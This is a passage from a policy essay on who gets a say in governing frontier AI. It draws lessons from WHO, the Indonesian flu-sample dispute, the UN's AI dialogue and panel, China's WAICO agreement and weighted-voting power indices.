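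WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided that the country paid its dues for the current year. President Trump began the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 with dues still unpaid. By then the members had cut the planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. China has promised an extra $500 million over five years, and Health Policy Watch reported that China was in line for a Board seat from May 2026.

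The United States had only one vote among 194 members, but its departure still forced WHO to shrink. An American exit would damage an AI body more. WHO can fight Ebola without American money, though less well. An AI body would lose the leading American developers and most of the world's AI chips, and its remaining members could vote on release standards that hardly any frontier developer had to follow. Fear of an American exit could also shape the body's decisions long before the United States gave notice.

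Earmarking probably has an equivalent in AI. A testing office needs computing power and access to unreleased models, and developers can refuse that access unless a law compels them to grant it. A company could open one model to the testers and withhold another, or allow tests for cyberattacks but not for how the model treats people who write in Khmer. Equal votes on what to test would give states little control if the companies decided what was available for testing.

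### Indonesia's virus samples

Poorer states made more progress with WHO's richer members once they had something to withhold. For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza samples free of charge to a network that WHO coordinates, and companies used the strains to make vaccines. By early 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than anywhere else. Indonesia's government learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. It expected that Indonesians would be unable to get or afford enough of the vaccine, so it stopped sending samples.

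This alarmed health officials everywhere, because vaccine makers need recent strains and only Indonesia could supply the ones spreading there. Withholding them endangered everyone, including Indonesians. Critics could fairly say that the country was risking other people's lives, though its defenders could reply that the existing system already risked the lives of people who could not buy vaccines.

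After four years of talks, the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. A vaccine maker that wants samples from the network must sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. The options include donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to others. Companies that use the network also pay an annual contribution towards preparedness.

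The contracts bind companies directly, whereas a treaty binds only states, which then have to pass and enforce their own laws. Companies also have to sign before they receive the samples, while they still need WHO to provide them.

Indonesia had one vote both before and after it stopped sharing viruses, so its vote does not explain the change. But the votes of other poorer states probably helped turn its grievance into a rule that also protects countries with no virus to withhold.

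However, the framework ties the contracts to physical samples, and a company can now design a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence. If someone has already published the sequence, the company may not need a sample and so may never have to sign a contract.

COVID-19 showed how much this matters. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, which helped companies to develop vaccines very quickly. Rich countries then bought several times what they needed while poorer ones waited, according to a lawyer quoted in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'*

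WHO responded to that experience with the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted on May 20, 2025, according to WHO. In the committee vote the day before, 124 states voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Iran, Italy, Poland and Russia. KBIA reports that governments got the votes only by postponing the most contentious details. The United States had already left the talks.

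The agreement sets a target for participating manufacturers to allocate 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests to WHO in a pandemic, for countries that need them. They are to donate at least half of that share. Companies that choose not to participate have no such obligation.

The unfinished part is an annex on who shares pathogens and genetic data, and on what terms. Despite KBIA's headline, no country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts this annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. Sixty states must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Negotiators missed the May 2026 Assembly deadline for the annex. They now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

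Countries disagree mainly about when companies should have to commit themselves. Many poorer countries want guarantees before they share anything. Some propose a database open only to registered users who have signed a contract with WHO. Richer countries accept the 20% target but object to conditions on the use of data, which they say would slow research when speed matters most. A scientist who studies how a new virus enters human cells, for example, has to combine its genetic data with data on human proteins.

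James Love, who runs the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International, suggests a compromise in which anyone could use the data, but a company would have to accept fairness conditions before selling the resulting product in a given country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, replies that poorer states would lose their bargaining power, because a company could refuse if WHO approached it for a contract five years later.

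Shashikant's worry is reasonable for a country whose market is too small to matter much to the company. Love's plan would work better if many countries set the same conditions together.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing such basic terms as what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases should take part, and to whom an advisory group should report. Some delegations saw no reason to rush with so much at stake. But delay weakens their position, because the United States is offering individual countries health aid in exchange for pathogen data, and each country that accepts leaves the others with less data to withhold.

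### What could countries withhold from AI developers?

Indonesia's leverage was unusual because it alone controlled something that companies needed and nobody could quickly replace, and because each new strain renewed the need. Countries outside the United States and China have no single resource that gives them the same position in frontier AI, but they do hold several things that developers want.

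**Markets** are the most widely shared of these. A government can forbid the sale of a model unless the developer accepts certain terms, as Love proposes for vaccines. The European Union already places duties on companies that sell general-purpose models there, and they have good reason to comply because its market is large and rich. A developer could much more easily give up sales in Ghana, which has 34 million people. Ghana could join its neighbours in setting common conditions, but each government would be tempted to make its own deal, as some now do with pathogen data. A ban also hurts the country that imposes it, since its hospitals and businesses lose the model. The threat of a ban is more credible if a rival developer, perhaps a Chinese one, can supply something nearly as good.

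**Data** most resembles a virus sample, but it usually gives a government less bargaining power. Developers have already copied much of the public internet, and a government cannot take those copies back. Shashikant's problem is at its worst here, because the companies got the material before anyone asked them to sign an agreement. Governments have more to bargain with when developers need new data. A developer that wants to serve Khmer speakers well needs recordings, texts and people who can judge its answers, and Cambodia could set conditions on the use of its public archives or health records. But a frontier model does not have to be very good at Khmer. Cambodia could bargain for better service in Khmer, with little chance of influencing what developers do elsewhere.

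Minerals can give a country power over an industry. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and prices rose sharply after it suspended exports in 2025. But this hurt battery manufacturers most, since AI chips use very little cobalt. China produces nearly all the world's gallium, which some specialised chips require, but China is already a deciding state. Countries that export copper could raise the cost of data centres, but they would also raise the cost of houses and power lines, and lose income while buyers looked elsewhere.

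Sites and energy give a country more leverage once a data centre is built. Before then, the company can bargain with several governments, which compete by offering cheap land, power and tax breaks. Afterwards, the company cannot move the buildings, so the host can demand more. This helps Gulf states with money and plentiful energy much more than a country that struggles to meet its own demand for electricity. Even a successful host depends on chips that the United States can refuse to license for export.

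The closest match to Indonesia's position is in chipmaking. Developers depend on TSMC in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. If either government blocked exports, frontier developers would have no adequate replacement for years, so Taiwan and the Netherlands come close to being deciding states. But both are rich and rely on the United States for their security, so neither is likely to use this power on behalf of Ghana or Cambodia. The Netherlands has mostly used its export controls to limit sales to China, under American pressure.

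Poorer countries would therefore need to combine several weak forms of leverage before developers have what they want. Equal votes could help, because a body in which these countries have a majority could negotiate one standard contract for all of them. The body would still need something to offer or withhold. WHO could make vaccine companies sign because it coordinated the network that held the samples, but no international AI body controls anything comparable.

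Even a good contract would solve only part of the problem. The influenza framework gave countries a claim to vaccines but no say in how companies develop or test them. An AI version might require developers to reserve access to models like Mythos 5 for hospitals and power companies in poorer countries. That would address the Ghanaian electricity company's complaint about the access rule, but it would give Ghana no influence over a release standard or a halt.

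Access would also be less secure than a delivery of vaccines. A country keeps the doses it has received whatever happens to the agreement afterwards, but it can use a model that runs on a developer's servers only while the developer and its government allow it. A contract for reserved access would need to specify what happens when a government orders the company to break it, as Washington in effect ordered Anthropic to do with its foreign customers' contracts on June 12.

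## Equal votes in AI bodies: the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization

WHO's equal votes give states some power because the Assembly can use them to adopt treaties, regulations and a budget. The United Nations has given every state an equal place in its new forum on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the forum adopts nothing binding. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) looks more like WHO, with a council, dues and a voting rule, though its founding agreement is not yet in force.

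### A seat at the Global Dialogue

The Dialogue's founding text is Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on August 26, 2025. Governments take part alongside companies, universities, engineers and civil society groups. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the forum's website, describes the task as discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices, and says that "every country has a seat at the table".

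A country can speak from that seat but cannot vote on a release standard, a halt or an access rule, because the Dialogue cannot adopt any of them. Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, observes that the UN's AI initiatives cannot produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty.

The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, within weeks of the American order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. A Cambodian delegate could have told the meeting that safety tests miss failures in Khmer, and a Ghanaian delegate could have complained about the list of trusted partners, but neither could have required the US government or a developer to respond.

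The session's main product was a summary by its two chairs, published in September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the chairs noted that views still differ on what AI governance should cover, what should come first and which institutions it needs. A chairs' summary is a weak basis for holding anyone to account because no government has to agree to its wording.

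The second session, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, will be harder because governments are meant to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The ambassadors of South Korea, which has about 52 million people, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 47,000, will chair the talks. The result will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027. It will not be law, but governments will at least have negotiated it, so others can quote it back to them.

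### What governments asked for

Governments and other groups sent the organisers about 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva session. Governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and access to AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

Governments may represent their people poorly on AI. Ministers want an AI industry and better tools for their own departments, while the people they represent may care more about protection from the technology. If so, a body that gives states equal votes would give safety too little weight, even if it counted the votes fairly.

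But the other groups were not a cross-section of the public either. Governments made at most 13% of the submissions, even assuming all 193 UN members wrote in. The rest came from unelected organisations and people with the time, English and interest to write to the UN. A university or campaign group in a rich country can more easily spare someone to draft a submission than a farmers' union in Zambia can. A government that puts capacity-building first may better reflect what its people want than a research institute that puts safety first.

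The two priorities also overlap, since a regulator that learns to test models builds capacity and improves safety. So the ranking shows a difference in emphasis. Opinion surveys in the same countries would be needed to tell whether governments' priorities or those of the other groups are further from the public's.

The difference still matters for 2027, because only governments will negotiate the common understandings. Companies, academics and campaigners can submit their views, but governments, the group that put capacity-building first, will decide the final list of priorities.

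### Forty experts and the places they come from

Resolution 79/325 also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which must present its findings at every Dialogue. The United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* calls the panel the first global scientific body on AI. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026 and has since begun publishing thematic briefs.

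The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, disclose conflicts of interest and elect two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI modalities resolution count*. Under the resolution, the panel should be balanced by gender and region and can have at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. This cap prevents American or Chinese scientists from filling the panel, but it also limits India, with 18% of the world's people, to 5% of the seats. More than 150 countries have no member because there are only 40 seats.

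The Secretary-General proposed the 40 names as a single list, and the General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not take part. American diplomats objected that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate. With equal votes, the other members clearly defeated a deciding state, but the defeat had very little effect on the United States. The panel's reports may inform policy but do not prescribe it, and no American company has to show the panel an unreleased model.

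Governments had argued earlier about how much control they should have over the experts. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He says those countries wanted governments to have a bigger part in nominating experts and a loose role in guiding the panel's administration, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

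Both sides had a point. A government with no part in the nominations has little reason to think a scientist from its region represents it, and most developing countries have few other ways to join the debate. But a government that uses AI to watch its critics could nominate someone who would leave surveillance out of the report.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with this tension by giving governments and scientists separate jobs. Governments help set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, and scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. This gives governments a stake in the findings, but each cycle takes six or seven years. On that schedule, an assessment of AI that began in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, would be coming out about now. The AI panel reports every year and can issue its briefs even faster, with less scientific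 checking.

Members who are independent of governments can still have ties to companies. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The cap on affiliations does not prevent this, because it applies to each firm separately. Having some members from these firms is probably useful, since much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies, but these members also have the most to lose from an unwelcome finding.

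Under the definition of representation used here, the panel's experts do not represent their regions. Nobody in Southeast Asia authorised a Southeast Asian member to act for them, and because members serve in a personal capacity, advancing their region's interests isn't their job. They can still contribute knowledge. A computer scientist who grew up speaking Khmer may notice that a safety test was written only in English, or that a low-cost fix depends on the regulator having 50 engineers. She can put the problem in the report, whereas a panel drawn entirely from California and Beijing might have left it out.

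She cannot accept a risk on Cambodians' behalf or trade stricter tests for better access. If she gets something wrong, Cambodians cannot remove her, and the General Assembly's main sanction is to appoint someone else when her term ends. People from the same region may also have different interests. A professor in Singapore may have more in common with one in London than with a rice farmer across the border. Regional balance is a sensible rule for choosing whose knowledge goes into a report, but officials should be careful not to cite the panel's membership as proof that a region has been represented.

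### WAICO's founding agreement

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counted 10 African and 12 Asian states among them, along with others including Russia, Brazil and Serbia. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies. It lists all 37 members, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya, South Africa and Vietnam. By November, China's foreign ministry referred to 38 founding members.

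According to Magliveras, Article 2 of the agreement sets out WAICO's purposes, which are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and deal with risks together. Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions, which are to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help members build skills, encourage open-source development, and coordinate members' strategies, rules and technical standards.

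Article 5 establishes two organs, a Council of all the members and a Secretariat that carries out its decisions. Under Article 6, the Council makes the decisions and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The chairperson's powers are still undefined. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and admit observers, but SESEC mentions only non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, so a trade union or a patients' group would have to go through a government.

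Under Article 9, members pay annual dues based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates the world's mail. The Council may adjust the dues for a country's level of development and ability to pay. The postal union has ten classes, from 1 unit to 50, and an extra class of half a unit for the least developed countries, so the largest payers owe 100 times as much as the smallest. On the UN's own scale, which WHO follows, China pays about 20,000 times as much as the smallest contributors.

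This flatter scale would stop China from paying for nearly everything through dues, which would limit one kind of influence over the other members. But it would also make it hard to raise much money from dues. If China paid at the top rate and owed $10 million, the poorest members would owe $100,000 each, compared with $500 at the UN's ratio. Unless the Council departs substantially from the postal scale, its budget will either be small or come mostly from sources other than dues.

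Article 9 allows WAICO to take money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and to earn revenue from joint projects. The Council has to approve outside contributions, which must not distort or restrict the organisation's purposes. That condition would rule out a gift made on the demand that WAICO drop a subject. It probably wouldn't rule out an AI company's funding for training courses built around its own models, since spreading access to AI is one of the purposes. WHO's experience with earmarked money suggests that the second kind of gift would affect WAICO's work more.

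Article 10 of the agreement opens membership to any state, subject only to the Council's approval. Under Article 17, a member can leave with at least a year's notice but still owes any unpaid dues. The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it, under Article 15.

Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on November 6, 2026. Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman describing China, three days later, as the first country to do so. No second ratification was publicly known by early December, so the agreement needs two more. Xinhua's July headline, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), was therefore premature.

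### How many votes carry a decision

Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of all members are present. Members first seek consensus. If "every effort" to reach it fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. Each state has one vote, whatever its size or dues. The chairperson will presumably judge when every effort has failed, which could make that office more powerful than it looks.

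Magliveras calculates that with 29 members "any 13" could carry a decision, but the right number is 14. The quorum is two-thirds of the members, which is 19.33, rounded up to 20. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, so if all 20 vote, it needs 14. The figure of 13 may come from taking two-thirds of 19.33, which is just under 13, without rounding up the quorum first. If all 29 members attended and voted, a proposal would need 20 votes.

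If WAICO treats abstentions as WHO does, they reduce the number of votes needed, because an abstaining member counts toward the quorum but not in the vote. If one of the 20 abstains, 13 of the remaining 19 votes are enough. If ten abstain, seven are enough.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if half of that quorum abstains | Votes needed if every member attends and votes |
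|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 26 |

WAICO could soon be operating with three members, since that is enough for it to start work. A single member could then take decisions, as Magliveras warns, but only if two members attend and the other abstains. If both vote, they have to agree, because one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds.

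Suppose Laos and Kazakhstan ratify next. If only China and Laos came to a meeting, each could block the other. If Laos abstained to avoid offending its large neighbour, China would decide alone. If Kazakhstan came too, it and Laos could outvote China two to one. These outcomes matter more than they would in a mature organisation because the first Council will have to adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of dues. States that ratify later would join under rules written by two or three governments. Magliveras is right to worry that WAICO could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement, although his arithmetic needs correcting.

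Low turnout could be a problem with 38 members as well. If 26 attended and 17 of them abstained, six votes would be enough to accept a large gift from a company. A rule that at least half of all members must vote in favour would prevent this, though it might require amending the agreement.

Large members have no special protection either. The 37 members on SESEC's list have about 3.3 billion people by UN estimates for 2023, of whom 43% live in China and about 5% live in the 18 smallest members. If only the quorum of 26 attended a meeting, those 18 could outvote China, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil together. If all 38 members voted, China would need 12 others to join it to block a proposal.

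The small members seem very unlikely to use this power against their host. Abstaining is much safer for a small government than voting against China, and under the two-thirds rule, abstentions help whichever side votes. No one can say that the equal votes are real until the Council overrules China on something China cares about, and the Council has not yet met.

### The case for joining

Many of WAICO's members have had few other international AI bodies to join. The UN advisory body found that only six African and ten Asia-Pacific states had joined any of the seven AI initiatives it counted. SESEC lists 13 WAICO members from the African group and 15 from the Asia-Pacific group, so at least 12 WAICO members had joined none of the seven, and the true number is probably above 20. These states can join WAICO without first endorsing principles that others wrote.

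The agenda also matches what governments asked the UN for. According to Xinhua's report of the launch, Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Training and access to technology come before risk in its plans. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, came to Shanghai and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His presence probably added to WAICO's perceived legitimacy, though a UN official's endorsement doesn't give an organisation the right to make rules.

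Open-source AI would be useful to countries that worry about a repeat of June 2026. A hospital in Lusaka that has downloaded an open model can keep using it even if the developer's government later objects. The hospital would still need chips to run it and people to maintain it, and attackers could download the same model. But if WAICO helped members run open models themselves, they could keep using those models despite such objections, which a contract for reserved access cannot guarantee.

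A country can join WAICO without choosing China over the United States. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* notes that Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Kemelova (2026), in *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions*, also gives a say in the rules as a reason for joining, and reports that Kazakhstan has offered to host WAICO's first meeting. A member with other suppliers can risk disagreeing with China occasionally, while Cuba and Nicaragua have less room to do so.

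### One sponsor and no reviewer

WAICO depends unusually heavily on one state. China proposed it, drew in the members, ratified first and provides the headquarters. When the United States left WHO, the organisation kept its building, most of its staff and nearly every other rich member. If China gave WAICO a year's notice of withdrawal, the other members might have very little left to run. They would take this into account even if China hardly ever mentioned it.

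China is also the only member with developers near the frontier, so when WAICO matches members that need AI with members that can supply it, most of the advanced supply will be Chinese. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the spread of Chinese-led standards. Standards are the more lasting concern, because a ministry that has trained its staff on one country's systems and written its procurement rules around them will find it expensive to switch, even if every vote in the Council was free and fair.

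China's backers could reply that American companies already have this kind of influence in much of the world without giving anyone a vote. That is a fair objection to the status quo but a weaker defence of WAICO, because its members might only be adding dependence on China to their dependence on American companies.

WAICO has no body to review what it does. Its two organs are the Council and the Secretariat, and the Secretariat answers to the Council. If a Zambian electricity company bought a security tool through WAICO's matching service and the tool failed, the company could complain to its own government, which could raise the matter at a Council meeting hosted by the supplier's government. The agreement lets the Council create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up an independent complaints office. A proposal to do so would be a good early test of how the members want to use their votes.

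Even a Council that voted freely would have little power over frontier models. It can coordinate members' rules and technical standards, and Magliveras thinks it might in time adopt binding principles without a new treaty. But the functions in Article 3 do not include testing a model before release or halting one. The United States is outside WAICO, and the European Union, which has its own AI law, is unlikely to want to join. Among WAICO's members, only China's government could stop a frontier developer, and the other members have no vote on that decision.

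## Weighted votes, reserved seats and vetoes

The United States had one vote in WHO and would have one in WAICO, the same as Laos. The US government can already withdraw a frontier model with a single letter, so it has little reason to accept one vote in a body with real power over AI. It might join if offered extra votes, a guaranteed seat or a veto, all of which powerful states have obtained in other international bodies.

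### Why powerful states want more votes

*Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) gives two reasons for favouring large states. A typical decision affects more people in a large country than in a small one. And a powerful state with too little say may take part less, or use its influence behind the scenes to undo what the others decide.

These reasons support different weights. Weighting votes by the number of people affected would give India about four times as many votes as the United States. Weighting them by the ability to undo a decision would favour the countries with the chips and the AI companies. Governments that ask for weighted votes usually want them weighted by money or power. In 1985, for example, the US Congress passed the Kassebaum Amendment, which cut American payments to the United Nations unless members got votes on the budget in proportion to what they paid.

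Weighted votes can also bring in resources. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) describes a model by Blomberg and Broz in which rich countries pay more into the International Monetary Fund because their payments buy control over its policies. An AI body that offered votes in return for contributions might similarly gain computing power for testing, or access to unreleased models.

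About one in five intergovernmental organisations from the decades after the Second World War used weighted votes, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could prepare for very advanced AI. Weighted votes are common in development banks and in bodies that manage trade in a commodity, where each member's contribution is easy to measure.

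### Higher quotas and harder decisions

When members have different numbers of votes, the quota (the share of votes needed to pass a decision) matters a great deal. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) explain that a higher quota reduces each member's risk of exploitation because a majority can override fewer states. It also slows decisions and makes more proposals fail, because more states have to agree. Posner and Sykes find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, which they attribute more to the difficulty of this design problem than to the behaviour of great powers.

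Unanimity is the extreme case because it gives every member a veto. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* suggests that so many bodies use it anyway because nobody can force a sovereign state to follow a decision it opposed. This applies strongly to frontier AI, since a large majority vote for a halt would not shut down a data centre in Texas if the United States had voted against it.

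What happens when no proposal passes also affects whom a high quota protects. A high quota protects companies and leaves people abroad exposed if companies may release a model unless the body objects. If companies must wait for the body's approval, the same quota protects people abroad from a dangerous release but also delays their access to a useful model. The World Trade Organization changed its default for trade disputes, so a final ruling now takes effect unless all members agree to reject it. An AI body could similarly let its testers order a halt that stands until members lift it with two-thirds of the votes.

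Posner and Sykes themselves suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the total cost is the square of the number bought. One vote costs 1 unit and ten votes cost 100. A member with a lot at stake can then outweigh several that barely care, much as Brighouse and Fleurbaey wanted. But if the units are money, the United States can buy ten votes far more easily than Ghana can, so an AI body would probably have to give every member an equal allowance of voting credits. Posner and Sykes accept that the idea may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

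### A vote without power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its *voting power*, which is how often its vote changes the result. The usual way to measure this takes its name from John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who set it out in 1965. List every group of members that could vote yes together. A group wins if its votes reach the quota. A member is *critical* in a winning group if the group would lose without it. Count the groups in which each member is critical, and call this number *η* (eta). Member *i*'s share of the power is then

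*β*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ / (*η*₁ + *η*₂ + … + *η*ₙ)

where *n* is the number of members.

The best-known case is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 until the Community's first enlargement in 1973, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. The quota for passing a measure was 12 of the 17 votes.

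Luxembourg had no power under a rule that required 12 votes to pass a decision, even though it had far more votes per person than West Germany. Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, calculates that Luxembourg had one vote for 310,000 people, while West Germany had one for every 13.6 million. Luxembourg's vote could change a result only if the other members on its side had exactly 11 votes. That could never happen, because every other member had an even number of votes.

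The six members can form 64 possible groups, including the empty one, and *Voting in the European Union* finds that 14 of them win. France, West Germany and Italy are each critical to 10 of these, Belgium and the Netherlands to 6 each, and Luxembourg to none. That gives the three largest members 23.8% of the voting power each and the next two 14.3% each. In 1976, after the six-member rule had ended, Brams and Affuso published what was probably the first academic demonstration that Luxembourg had had no voting power, according to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025).

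*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) notes that 12 votes were enough only when the Council had to act on a proposal from the European Commission. Other weighted votes also required the agreement of at least four of the six members. France, West Germany and Italy had 12 votes between them, but in those cases they still needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg.

Luxembourg also worked closely with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had decided their position by majority vote and cast their five votes together, Luxembourg would have had as much power as either partner, even under the plain rule. Small members of an AI body could pool their votes in the same way if they wanted similar things.

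### An AI body with votes by computing capacity

Suppose five states set up an AI body and divide 100 votes according to their computing capacity. A gets 60, B 20, C 10, D 6 and E 4.

With a quota of 51, A can pass any proposal on its own. The other four have 40 votes between them and can neither pass anything without A nor block A, so A has 100% of the power.

With a quota of 67, A needs at least 7 more votes. B or C alone can supply them, and so can D and E together. D alone cannot, because A and D together have only 66 votes. Of the 32 possible groups, 13 reach the quota.

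| Winning group | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 80 | A, B |
| A, C | 70 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 86 | A, B |
| A, B, E | 84 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 76 | A, C |
| A, C, E | 74 | A, C |
| A, D, E | 70 | A, D, E |
| A, B, C, D | 96 | A |
| A, B, C, E | 94 | A |
| A, B, D, E | 90 | A |
| A, C, D, E | 80 | A |
| A, B, C, D, E | 100 | A |

A is critical 13 times, B and C 3 times each, and D and E once each, for a total of 21. A therefore has 13/21 of the power, or 61.9%. B and C have 14.3% each, although B has twice as many votes as C, and D and E have 4.8% each.

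With a quota of 85, A needs 25 more votes, which it cannot get without B. Six groups win: ABC, ABD, ABCD, ABCE, ABDE and ABCDE. A and B are critical in all six, C is critical in ABC and ABCE, and D is critical in ABD and ABDE. E is never critical, because A, B and E together have 84 votes, one short of the quota. Members are critical 16 times in total, so A and B each have 37.5% of the voting power, C and D each have 12.5%, and E has none.

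Finally, if the quota stays at 67 but at least three members must agree, AB and AC no longer win, which leaves 11 winning groups. A is critical in all of them. Each of the others is critical only in the three groups made up of itself, A and one more member. The total is 11 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 23 critical positions, so A has 47.8% of the power and the others have 13.0% each.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Groups that can pass a proposal |
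|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 votes | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 of 32 |
| 67 votes | 61.9% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 13 of 32 |
| 85 votes | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 6 of 32 |
| 67 votes and three members | 47.8% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 11 of 32 |

The last column shows Posner and Sykes's trade-off, since fewer groups can act as the quota rises. But a higher quota doesn't protect every member. Raising it from 67 to 85 gives B a veto and takes away the little power E had. Requiring a group to have at least three members helps D and E much more, and it blocks only two groups that could have acted before.

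A keeps a veto under all four rules because the other members together have only 40 votes. In a real body, the largest member's position could be even stronger. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so if votes were proportional to compute, the United States could pass decisions alone under a quota of 67.

Weighting votes by computing capacity would also encourage the race that the body is meant to restrain. If the body updated the weights every year, the states that built data centres fastest would gain votes. Fixed weights would avoid this but would soon be out of date.

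Critics of the Banzhaf index object that it treats every combination of votes as equally likely, even though some governments tend to vote together and others tend to oppose each other. Leech replies that the index measures the power that the rules give each member, which is the right measure for designing rules. Forecasting what a body will do is a different task that requires evidence about how its members behave.

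That evidence would matter a lot in an AI body. Suppose D and E depend on A for chips and always vote with it. Together the three have 70 votes, so at a quota of 67 they can pass anything, and B and C lose all their power. The three-member requirement doesn't help B and C, because A, D and E meet it on their own. At a quota of 85, B still has its veto, but C has no power.

None of these rules gives any power to a country outside the body. If Ghana is not a member, it belongs to no group in the count, so its share of the power is zero whatever the quota. A better voting rule may protect E from A, but people in Ghana gain only if some member decides to speak for them.

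### The IMF and the American veto

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, uses weighted votes. Each of its 191 members has a small number of basic votes and many more that depend roughly on the size of its economy. The United States has 16.49% of the total, Japan 6.14%, China 6.08% and Ghana 0.18%.

Most IMF decisions need half of the votes. Petróczy calculates that the United States has 23.26% of the voting power on these decisions, well above its 16.49% share of the votes, while Japan, China and Germany have slightly less power than their votes suggest. Changes to members' shares and amendments to the IMF's founding agreement need 85% of the votes. The United States is the only country that can block these changes alone, because all the other members together have 83.51%.

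Yet the Banzhaf index at a quota of 85% gives the United States only 2.91% of the power, the same as Japan, China and Germany. Very few groups hold far more than 85% of the votes, so a winning group can rarely lose a large member and still win. Large members therefore get nearly equal scores. But to stop a proposal, Japan has to find allies with almost 9% of the votes, while the United States can do it alone. A single index can hide the difference between the power to prevent a decision and the power to get one passed.

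Leech argues in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* that the 85% rule also works against an active American role, because it makes all proposals harder to pass, including American ones. He recommends simple majorities for all decisions. Petróczy suggests a more modest change, to a quota of 58% or 60%, which would bring members' power closest to their share of the votes. At 58%, the United States would have 16.94% of the power, but only 26% of all possible groups of members could pass a proposal, compared with about half at the usual quota.

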